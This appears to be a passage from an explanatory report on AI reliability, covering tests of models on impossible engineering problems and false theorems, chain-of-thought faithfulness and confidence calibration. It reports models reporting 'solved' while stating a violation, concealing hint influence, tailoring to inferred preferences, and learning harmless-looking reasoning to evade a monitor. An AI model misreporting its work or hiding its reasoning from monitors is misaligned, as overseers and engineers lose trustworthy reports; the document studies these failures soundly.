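A problem is valid if its margin is negative and flawed if it is positive. The main set had 20 valid and 20 flawed beam problems, with margins of 0.3% to 30% in either direction. It also had 18 valid and 18 flawed disk problems, with margins of 0.3% to 6%.

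The models had no tools and no warning that a problem might be impossible. They had to return numerical answers and one status for the whole problem, "solved" or "cannot solve". A model was counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required value. Rejecting a valid problem counted as a false alarm. In separate calls, the models had to calculate only the limit and passed if their error was less than half the original problem's margin.

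One flawed beam has a limit of about 1.701 and a stated load factor of 2.211. Its margin is 2.211/1.701 − 1, or about 0.30, so the stated load is 30% beyond collapse. The problem asks for four quantities:

- the load factor at which the first hinge forms
- the place where it forms
- the largest load factor the beam can withstand under repeated loading
- the bending moment that remains at the middle support after the loads have risen to 2.211 and gone

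The first three don't depend on the stated load, so they have valid answers. The fourth has none, because the beam would collapse before the load factor reached 2.211. Claude Opus 5 wrote that 2.211 exceeded the collapse factor of 1.701, but it used the moments at the point of collapse instead, gave 24.5 kN·m as the answer and reported the problem as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply could spot the substitution, but a program that checked only the status would pass the number on.

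### Calculating the limit without applying it

On the main set, the models differed far more in rejecting flawed problems than in calculating the limits.

| Model | Flawed beams rejected (of 20) | Flawed disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems solved (of 38) | False alarms (of 38) | Limits calculated (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 9 |
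| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 31 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 34 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 9 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected all 32 flawed problems in a finer set, with margins as small as 0.01%. In total, each model rejected all 70 flawed problems and none of the 70 valid ones.

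Opus 5 solved every valid beam and calculated all ten limits, but it rejected only one flawed beam. It accepted seven of the eight beams that were 10% or 30% beyond collapse. Imprecise arithmetic probably doesn't explain this, because no model's median error in calculating the limits was above 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. However, the models calculated the limits in separate calls, so those results don't show what a model calculated while answering the full problem.

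A test needs valid problems too, as GPT-6-Luna's results show. It rejected 19 of the 20 flawed beam problems, almost as many as the best models, but solved only two of the 20 valid ones. Across beams and disks, it wrongly rejected 18 of 38 valid problems, so most of its rejections are weak evidence that it had noticed a flaw. Gemini 4 Argon scored low on beams mainly because it gave no answer to 15 flawed problems, ten of them because it ran out of time after 45 minutes. It accepted only two. The unanswered problems count as misses, but they don't give an engineer a false number to use in a design.

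Yang and Wang used a text-matching rule to sort the 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted and answered a flawed problem. Twenty-seven replies, all from the two Opus models, stated the violation or gave a limit below the requested value. In another 29, the answer fitted a changed problem that had a solution, such as a beam with a stronger section at the support. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. These counts are approximate. Labels from another developer's model matched the rule's on 83 of 94 sampled replies, but agreement in one category fell short of the standard set in advance, and no person checked the labels.

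### Judging feasibility and rejecting a request

A model that can calculate a limit but still accepts a request that violates it might be unable to judge whether a request is feasible. To test this, Yang and Wang generated 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them flawed. They asked models for full answers in two formats, one with a single status and one with a status for each answer. In a separate call, they asked only whether the beam could carry the stated load without collapsing, or whether the disk could reach the stated speed without bursting.

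| Model | Full-answer format | Flawed problems accepted | Of these, rejected when asked only about feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | One status | 21 of 40 | 21 |
| Opus 5 | Status for each answer | 20 of 40 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (beams only) | One status | 6 of 20 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (beams only) | Status for each answer | 5 of 20 | 5 |

When asked only whether a problem was feasible, both models rejected every flawed problem they received and no valid ones. GPT-6-Luna improved instead on the valid disks, accepting all 20, whereas it had rejected 10 to 13 of them when giving full answers, depending on the format. It also rejected 14 of the 20 flawed disks.

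For Opus 5, most of the gap came from very small violations. Of the 21 flawed problems it accepted with a single status, 17 violated the limit by no more than 0.1%. An engineer might ignore a violation that small, although all the data in these problems were stated to be exact. The feasibility question also specifies what to check, much as a user can warn a model that a log is missing. So the result shows that the model can judge feasibility when prompted, but not that it did so during the full answer and then disregarded its judgement.

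The text of the accepted replies gives more direct evidence about Opus 5. With a single status, ten of its 21 accepted replies stated the violation, and five more gave a limit below the requested value. None of Gemini's 11 accepted replies contained a limit, so the model may not have calculated one. The two models could have the same gap for different reasons.

*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* offers a possible explanation for why models answer impossible questions. It tested models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on impossible maths and code questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A single direction in a model's internal activity separated answerable questions from impossible ones before the model began to write. This direction was almost unrelated to the one behind safety refusals, so recognising an impossible question did not trigger a refusal. Nguyen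 and colleagues likewise found signs that a question was unanswerable inside models that answered it anyway. Neither study examined Opus 5 or Gemini, whose internal activity outside researchers can't inspect.

### Three objections to the test

*The figures might be rounded.* A span printed as 7.7 m could be anything from 7.65 m to 7.75 m, and a slightly different beam might carry the load. Yang and Wang recalculated the limits with every input moved to the edges of its rounding range. Under the looser of two rounding rules, all the flawed beams at 3% or less and all the flawed disks at 1% or less could become feasible. The beams at 10% and 30% remained impossible in every combination tested. Rounding may excuse the small misses, but not the seven large ones by Opus 5.

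Fable 5.1 seems to allow for some rounding. On a separate set of beams, it rejected none of the six that were 0.03% beyond collapse but all six that were 0.1% beyond. However, it also missed some larger violations elsewhere.

*The original text of the beam problem left an assumption unstated.* Two beam sections of different strength meet at the middle support, and under standard theory the hinge forms in the weaker one. If a model used the stronger section instead, 14 of the 20 flawed beams would have a valid answer. Both solvers used the weaker section, so they couldn't have exposed the omission.

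Yang and Wang therefore ran the same beams again, with and without two added statements, one giving the rule about the weaker section and the other saying that the data were exact. With both statements, Opus 5 rejected five of the 20 flawed beams, up from none, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected three, up from one. Neither change was statistically significant. Opus 5's answers for the 15 flawed beams it still accepted were now all based on the weaker section, and in 13 of them it wrote that the load was infeasible. The missing assumption therefore explains why some answers fitted a stronger beam, but it doesn't explain why the model kept reporting "solved".

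Each reply had one status for four answers, so a model could decline the impossible moment only by also withholding three valid answers. The instruction was also ambiguous, because it called for "cannot solve" if the model could not "give a valid answer", and on these beams it could give three. Yang and Wang compared this format with two alternatives on the original 20 flawed beams, running all three at about the same time. Opus 5 rejected 3 beams under the ordinary instruction, 10 when the instruction said to decline if *any* requested quantity had no valid value, and 14 when each answer had its own status. In those 14 replies, it declined only the impossible moment and got the other three answers right. There were no false alarms.

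Much of Opus 5's poor score on the original beams therefore came from the instructions. But the format that included a status for each answer didn't help consistently on the new problems. With it, Opus 5 rejected 12 of 20 flawed beams, up from eight, but eight of 20 flawed disks, down from 11. Gemini rejected eight of 20 flawed beams with either format.

The idea that a model accepts an impossible problem to keep its valid answers also led to two predictions, and both failed for Opus 5. The first was that separate statuses would recover few of the missed disks, because a flawed disk has only one valid answer to lose. They recovered four of five. The second was that, on another set of beams, Opus 5 would reject fewer flawed problems when rejection meant losing more valid answers. It rejected 14 of 20 when the impossible moment was the only quantity requested and 18 of 20 when the problem also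 requested three quantities with valid answers.

### Supplying the limit, a tool or a penalty

Giving the models the limit worked best. For the new problems, Yang and Wang added a reference sheet that listed the correct limit and whether the requested value was above or below it. Across three models, this raised rejection to 79 of 80 flawed problems with a single status and 80 of 80 with separate statuses. The test can't show whether the models applied the mechanics or just responded to the word "above". Even with the sheet, GPT-6-Luna still rejected 12 or 13 of the 20 valid disks.

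A tool for running Python code made no detectable difference to Opus 5's or Fable 5.1's results. With the tool, Opus 5 still accepted 28 flawed problems. In 22 of them, its own code had printed a limit below the requested value, but it accepted the problem anyway.

Another prompt offered one point for a correct answer, took away nine for a wrong one, and told the model to answer only if it was more than 90% confident. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 flawed disks, up from five, and Opus 5 rejected all 18, up from nine, with no false alarms. Opus 5 rejected only seven of the 20 flawed beams, up from one. Haiku 5.5 started rejecting 16 of the 20 valid beams. Of the gains in rejecting flawed problems, only Opus 4.8's on disks remained significant after correction for 40 comparisons. The prompt mentions both declining and the penalty, so either could have caused the change.

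### Flaws that a reader could repair

Engineering problems can also be impossible because two pieces of information conflict. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models on this and other flaws, using 30 pairs of problems from five areas of mechanics. Each pair had a valid version and a flawed one that differed in a single value or assumption.

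In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading that shows the end 2.84 mm lower. GPT-6-Astra rejected the problem. Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict but ignored the gauge, gave the answers for a lifted beam and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 used it in its calculation.

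Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 of them answered a corrected problem. Eight of the 12 were replies to the gauge problems, where an engineer could reasonably set aside one bad reading. The main fault in these replies is the label, which did not reject the problem. In five of the 11, the correction appeared in the prose but not in the structured answer, so a program that read every field would still have missed it.

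A model that solved more valid problems did not necessarily reject more flawed ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected seven of the 30 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

When "flawed" replaced "cannot solve" and the models were also asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems instead of 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 instead of nine. But this format can also reduce correct answers on valid problems. Of the 30 valid versions, Opus 4.8 solved 19 instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29.

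This earlier study has two weaknesses. Opus 5's 12 rejections came from a repeat test. In three runs with the same prompt about a day earlier, it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results normally vary that much. The second weakness is that the altered value alone separated flawed problems from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, so a model might have noticed an unusual number without doing the mechanics. The beam and disk study removed this clue, which lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.57, close to chance.

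### Proofs of false statements

A similar problem arises in mathematics when a user asks for a proof of something untrue. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* found that older models often treated faulty problems as sound. *BrokenMath* (2025) extended the test to proofs by turning competition theorems into plausible but false ones. According to INSAIT's announcement, it contains 504 false theorems that experts have verified.

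BrokenArXiv applies the idea to current research. Its developers take a statement from the abstract of a new paper, change it so that it must be false if the original is true, for instance by reversing an implication, and ask a model to prove it (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). The model fails if it claims to have a proof, and succeeds if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. A judge model only has to decide whether the reply attempts a proof, and manual checks showed that it was almost always right.

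The May 2026 results cover 87 false statements from February to April. The other columns show scores on proofs from the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and on research questions with a definite answer.

| Model | False statements handled correctly | Olympiad proofs | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 74.4% | 66.4% |
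| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 at olympiad proofs, but it claimed to prove more than twice as many false statements. In the engineering tests, too, models of similar ability rejected invalid problems at very different rates. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were released close together, so the gap between them suggests that developers can improve this behaviour quickly.

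BrokenArXiv counts "I can't prove this" as a success and contains no true statements, so a model that declined every request would score 100%. GPT-5.5 probably doesn't lead just because it refuses indiscriminately, since it also did well on the other two tests. But those results don't show how often it would decline to prove a true research statement. The valid beam and disk problems provided the equivalent false-alarm rate for engineering.

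## Does a model's explanation show how it reached its answer?

An operator can ask a model why the pump tripped, or why the model concluded that the strainer was the cause. The first answer is about the pump, so the operator can check it against the log or the dismantled pump. The second is about the model's reasoning, and nothing in the plant can confirm it. People easily confuse the two because a model usually supports both with the same facts, such as a fall in suction pressure just before the trip.

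An explanation of a model's reasoning is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a faithful explanation must identify every factor that mattered and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer, though it may omit minor internal steps. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them). An explanation can be plausible, useful and correct about the technical problem without being faithful.

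Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers often treat it as one. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the methods or safety arguments depended on the chain of thought reflecting what the model had computed. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

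### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Suppose the model attributes a pump trip to a worn bearing. The operator asks again, adding that the shift supervisor suspects the strainer. The model now attributes the trip to the strainer and cites the fall in suction pressure. This explanation might be sound, but it omits the supervisor's suspicion, which changed the answer.

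Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the real question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

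In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of those runs. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

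The rate also depended on the kind of hint and the judging method. The method used for the last column below counted every run whose reasoning contained a telltale phrase, and a panel of three judge models assessed the rest.

| What the hint told the model | Openly relied on, Sonnet judging | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
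| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion, most likely because the models often mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for their choice. In the pump case, a similar reply would mention the supervisor's view and then appear to reach the same conclusion independently.

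The design of a test strongly affects how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is found to acknowledge a hint that changed its answer. Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 39%, Chua and Evans 59%, and Young 74.8%. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' figure to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even in Young's test, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint for about a quarter of the changed answers.

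### What the reader sees

Many users read only the final answer, which usually reveals less than the reasoning before it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for words related to a misleading hint in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed the hint. These words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers.

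These counts are rough, because a model can write "source" or "evaluation" without referring to the hint, and the search misses paraphrases. But the choice of keywords alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The gap also affects tests of the newest closed models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of those models' reasoning.

A hint can also reach a model through a document or tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The hints revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, in either the user's message or a tool's result. Some stated the preference outright, while others were raw emails or notes that implied it. For answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the model had written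 in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models stated a decision to tailor their answer to the preference less often when the hint came from a tool than when identical wording came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference. In every model, the share of all answers that followed the preference without stating such a decision was higher for tools. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. Only 43% to 58% of the answers matched the preference, so some matches may be coincidences that involved no tailoring. Still, if technical hints work the same way, a theory in a retrieved maintenance note could sway a diagnosis and leave less trace in the reasoning than the same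 theory typed by the operator.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hint tests infer what influenced a model from its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. The study, which also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal, examined how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

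Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel routes a model used to add 36 and 59. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. The only number in the low to middle nineties that ends in 5, as 6 plus 9 does, is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

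Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it with a "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has an addition module that uses circular representations of numbers. These findings concern only how the models add, so they don't show whether those models would also describe the schoolbook method.

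Claude explained the sum after answering, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can produce it, and Anthropic found examples where it did and others where it didn't. When the model wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no trace of.

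The model could also work backwards from a hint. Barez and colleagues recount an example in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5, gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine, and then "derived" 4 from it, so a reader would see an ordinary forward calculation.

Such tracing can't yet serve as a routine check. Anthropic reports that it captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand the result.

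### Why the account and the computation differ

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and learning to predict this text teaches the model to produce similar explanations. Where the text contains only a sum and its result, the model has to produce the result directly, and training strengthens whatever internal method works without checking whether it matches the explanation.

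The same would apply to a diagnosis. Fault reports show how engineers justify their conclusions, but not how the model weighs the words of a prompt.

Barez and colleagues also point to how models are built. A model processes information along many routes at once, while a written explanation presents one step after another. If several routes lead to the same answer, the explanation may describe only one of them, or one that made no difference. In earlier work they cite, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Most of the evidence on internal routes comes from smaller models. Altering the reasoning text can also make a model behave unpredictably for reasons unrelated to the missing step.

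Further training doesn't reliably make a model's explanation match how it reached its answer. Rewarding correct final answers leaves the explanation unchecked, and rewarding reasoning that looks good can make the explanation less informative. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which the reward also depended on a monitor that read the reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

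### Right answers with wrong reasons

A correct answer can come with a faulty explanation. Barez and colleagues describe models that made nonsensical leaps on hard competition mathematics problems and still reached the right solution. In a simpler example, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer. The engineering replies that stated a limit was violated but still reported "solved" were similarly inconsistent.

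Such errors suggest unfaithfulness but do not prove it. The model may have reached the answer by another route, but two mistakes can also cancel out, and in a multiple-choice test a bad argument can lead to the right option by luck.

Doctors have rated models' explanations in medicine, but the published results seldom separate explanations for right answers from those for wrong ones. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, published in September 2025, two clinicians reviewed every explanation that two models gave when checking electrocardiogram images for heart attacks.

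| Model | Explanations | Fully correct | Partly correct | Completely incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 | 5% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 32.4% | 13.5% | 54.1% |

These percentages include explanations for both right and wrong diagnoses, so they don't show how often a correct diagnosis had a wrong rationale. They also describe models reading an image, which may be harder for them than reasoning about a written case. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 analysis of DeepSeek-R1, judged the model's medical reasoning excellent overall, with few mistakes. It also found that longer outputs were more likely to be wrong, so length is a poor sign of careful reasoning.

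*MedGuideX* (2026) comes closer to judging the reasons separately from the answer. Physicians compared rationales from GPT-5 and a smaller model trained on clinical guidelines for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They didn't know which model had written which rationale, and they judged the smaller model's reasoning to be better. In a wider set of cases that included incorrect diagnoses, GPT-5's rationales contained 50.8% of the important steps in clinicians' own reasoning, and the smaller model's contained 62.8%. A missing step isn't necessarily an error, but a doctor who relied on the rationale would not see that part of the argument.

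*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which Llama 3.3 70B reasoned partly correctly but gave a wrong answer, and another in which flawed reasoning led to a right one. A doctor who recognised the sound steps in the first case might have accepted the wrong answer too.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A model has to write down intermediate results when a task is too long to complete internally before the next token. It uses those results in later steps, so the text is part of the computation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning should be most informative in these cases, and tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

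METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The clues taken from Anthropic's tests were so simple that every model could find the answer in them without writing out any reasoning. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including an email exchange in which the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser.

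Of the 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests, because a model can pass by showing the steps while misstating where they came from. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", for example, a model passes by writing that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR had also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

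OpenAI's o3 could still usually tell from the reasoning when a model had used a clue. It read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since any short text must leave out most of what a model computes. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Allowing more computation per question raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

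How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone monitoring a model for a complex forbidden plan may need only enough of the reasoning to spot the plan, and METR's results are encouraging for that purpose. But the pump operator wants to know whether the supervisor's remark determined the diagnosis. The model can use a remark like that without writing out any reasoning, so this kind of influence is the easiest for an explanation to leave out.

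### What a reader can still check

If a model fits its explanation to an answer it reached in another way, the explanation adds little evidence that the answer is right. The operator might think the supervisor and the model suspected the strainer independently, when the model had only supplied an argument for the supervisor's opinion. To test this, the operator can leave out the supervisor's remark and ask again several times in new conversations. If the model then usually blames the bearing, the remark probably affected its first answer, whatever reasons it gave.

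The explanation's claims about the pump are easier to check, because their truth doesn't depend on how the model reached them. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach in medicine. It scores the written reasoning, with separate notes for unsupported claims and for figures such as doses and lab values. It also warns against treating the scores as evidence of the model's internal process.

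For the pump, the model might write that suction pressure fell from 1.8 to 0.6 bar, a drop of two thirds, and that the manual sets the trip at 0.8 bar. The operator can look up both readings in the log, find the setting in the manual and redo the division. If all of that is correct, it supports the claim that low suction pressure tripped the pump. The claim that debris caused the low pressure needs separate evidence, such as debris found in the strainer.

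## How is a stated confidence tested?

A single case, such as one pump trip, can't show whether a stated confidence of 95% is calibrated, so a tester needs many questions with known answers. The tester records the model's answer and stated confidence for each question, marks each answer right or wrong, and checks how confidence relates to correctness.

The result of a confidence test depends on the measure, how the tester asks for the confidence, and whether the answer key is correct. Another kind of test, which doesn't require a numerical confidence, sets a penalty for wrong answers and checks whether the model declines the questions it should.

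### Scoring 100 diagnoses

Suppose two models diagnose the same 100 pump trips and each gets 78 right. The first, Varied, states 95% confidence in 80 diagnoses and 60% in the other 20. The second, Flat, states 78% confidence in every diagnosis.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 95% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 82.5% |
| Varied | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
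| Flat | 78% | 100 | 78 | 22 | 78% |

For the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in the group and *N* is the total number of answers. The formula gives 0.8 × |0.825 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10 for Varied and 0 for Flat.

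The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared distance between each stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum over answers of (*f* − *o*)²

A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to Varied's sum, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Varied's score is (66 × 0.0025 + 14 × 0.9025 + 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36)/100, or 0.176. More than two thirds of that comes from the 14 wrong answers at 95%. Flat's score is (78 × 0.0484 + 22 × 0.6084)/100, or about 0.172.

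The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. If there are *R* right and *W* wrong answers, *H* is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and *T* is the number of ties, then:

AUROC = (*H* + *T*/2) / (*R* × *W*)

Varied has 78 × 22 = 1,716 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 66 × 8 = 528 of them, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one has 60%. Another 66 × 14 + 12 × 8 = 1,020 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (528 + 510)/1,716, or about 0.605. Flat's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

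Flat has the better ECE and the better Brier score, yet its confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers. It can still have the better Brier score because that score combines calibration with discrimination. The score equals the variance of the outcomes (0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716), plus a term for miscalibration, minus a term for groups of answers whose accuracy differs from the average. Both terms are zero for Flat. For Varied, overconfidence at 95% adds 0.0125, while the differences in accuracy between groups subtract only 0.0081.

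An operator who kept records could correct Varied by reading every "95%" as 82.5%. This would remove the overconfidence penalty and lower Varied's Brier score to about 0.164, below Flat's, without changing its AUROC. This kind of correction can't improve Flat's scores.

A *reliability diagram* shows the confidence levels at which a model is miscalibrated. It plots each group's accuracy (vertical) against its average confidence (horizontal), so a perfectly calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. Varied has one point on the diagonal, at 60%, and one below it, where 95% confidence meets 82.5% accuracy. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. ECE does not distinguish the two because it ignores the sign of each gap. The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents, since a large gap may be based on only three or four.

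### What ECE can hide

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the tester groups answers by confidence. Suppose a model is right 46 times out of 50 at 82% confidence and 39 times out of 50 at 88%. It is underconfident by 10 points at the first level and overconfident by 10 points at the second. A tester who puts all 100 answers into one group for 80% to 90% confidence will find an average confidence of 85%, an accuracy of 85% and an ECE of 0.

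*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used ten groups of equal width. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used ten groups with equal numbers of answers, about ten each. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 90% by about 7 points on average, purely by chance, so small differences in ECE on a short test mean little.

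Papers also differ in which confidence levels they score. Most score only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for its confidence in all four options of each multiple-choice question. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that stated 25% for every option would have an ECE of 0. Their figures can't be compared with an ECE computed on chosen answers alone.

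A model with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error. The first model's 0% ratings are accurate, but they don't help a user who ignores them.

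### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's confidence level is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. A tester can also show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is true or false. Researchers call this method P(True), but they have carried it out in different ways. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of the token for "true". Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked the model for the probability as a number in a second request.

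Some testers ask the model to state its confidence in words instead of numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven levels, from "very low" to "very high", and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1. "Very high" therefore means 100%, so a model that was right 95% of the time at that level would count as overconfident.

Repeated sampling doesn't require the model to state its confidence. A simple version is to calculate the share of new answers that agree with the original. Meyer and colleagues' study used three extra answers, which allows only the scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and so produces many ties.

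These methods can give very different results for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its ECE was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with verbal levels.

Meyer and colleagues compared three of the methods in September 2026, on 99 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection.

| Model | Method | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
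|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Percentage with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Later true-or-false judgement | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three more answers | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Percentage with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Later true-or-false judgement | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
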